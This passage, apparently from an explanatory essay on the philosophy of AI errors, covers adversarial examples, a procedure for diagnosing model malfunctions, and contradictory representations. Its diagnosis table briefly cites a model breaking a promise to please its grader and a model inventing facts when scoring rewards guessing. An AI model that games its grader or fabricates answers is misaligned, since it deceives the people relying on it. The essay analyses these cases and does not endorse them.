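A network that uses such patterns is therefore not malfunctioning by the standard of training. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that researchers still had to find out whether the patterns are real features of the world or artefacts of how networks process images, like lens flare in a photograph. Preetum Nakkiran had already shown that some adversarial examples contain no such useful patterns, so the explanation does not cover every case. Adversarial changes to images can also influence people. In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people asked which of two slightly altered pictures looked more like a cat tended to choose the one altered to make networks classify it as a cat.

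### How to diagnose an error

A diagnosis should begin by naming the standard and whose standard it is, then look for a process that departed from it. Comparisons are better evidence of a departure than a wrong answer alone. Engineers can run the same code on different hardware, as Anthropic did, or compare a signal's reliability before and after a change. The last step is to test whether the processes that normally use the resulting state still can.

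| Error | Standard | Did a process depart from it? | Is the state used normally? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" replaces "Paris" because of the compiler bug | Keep the most probable token | Yes, the selection program | Apparently | A malfunction with a well-formed result |
| The model invents a birthday | Score as many points as possible, with no penalty | No | No sign of a problem | Optimal functioning with a badly chosen goal |
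| The model credits Karpathy with someone else's paper | Answer only when the evidence is good enough | Only if the signal was less reliable than usual | Yes, the signal overrides the default as it normally does | Probably an imperfect signal |
| The model breaks a promise to please the grader | Keep promises, as the developers intend | The whole model fails, but no broken part is known | Yes | A conflict between design and training |

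None of these errors seems to involve an ill-formed state. A better candidate would be a state in which a language model, after processing text about a table, has codes for both "pure red all over" and "pure green all over" attached to the table.

A system can represent contradictory contents without malfunctioning. A model that summarizes a trial, for example, may have to represent two witnesses who disagree about the colour of a car. But according to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Nicholas Shea argues that if a system is an agent, its representations must be coherent in some sense, and it must have a mechanism that keeps them so. Coherence is therefore part of the standard for an agent, and a diagnosis should check whether that mechanism has failed. A model that only predicts text may have no such mechanism, in which case its contradictions would not show that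 one had failed.

It also matters where the two codes are. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that many AI systems now combine language models with memory and other tools, which makes it unclear which part carries a given content. If the model has a code for a red table and the memory has one for a green table, each code may be well-formed by itself, like maps by different cartographers.

If both codes belong to one vector and one description of the table, researchers can test the combination as they would an Othello square with codes for both "mine" and "yours". If no later layer could use the combination normally, and researchers could trace it to a mechanism that had stopped working, it would show both signs Green expects of an ill-formed representation.
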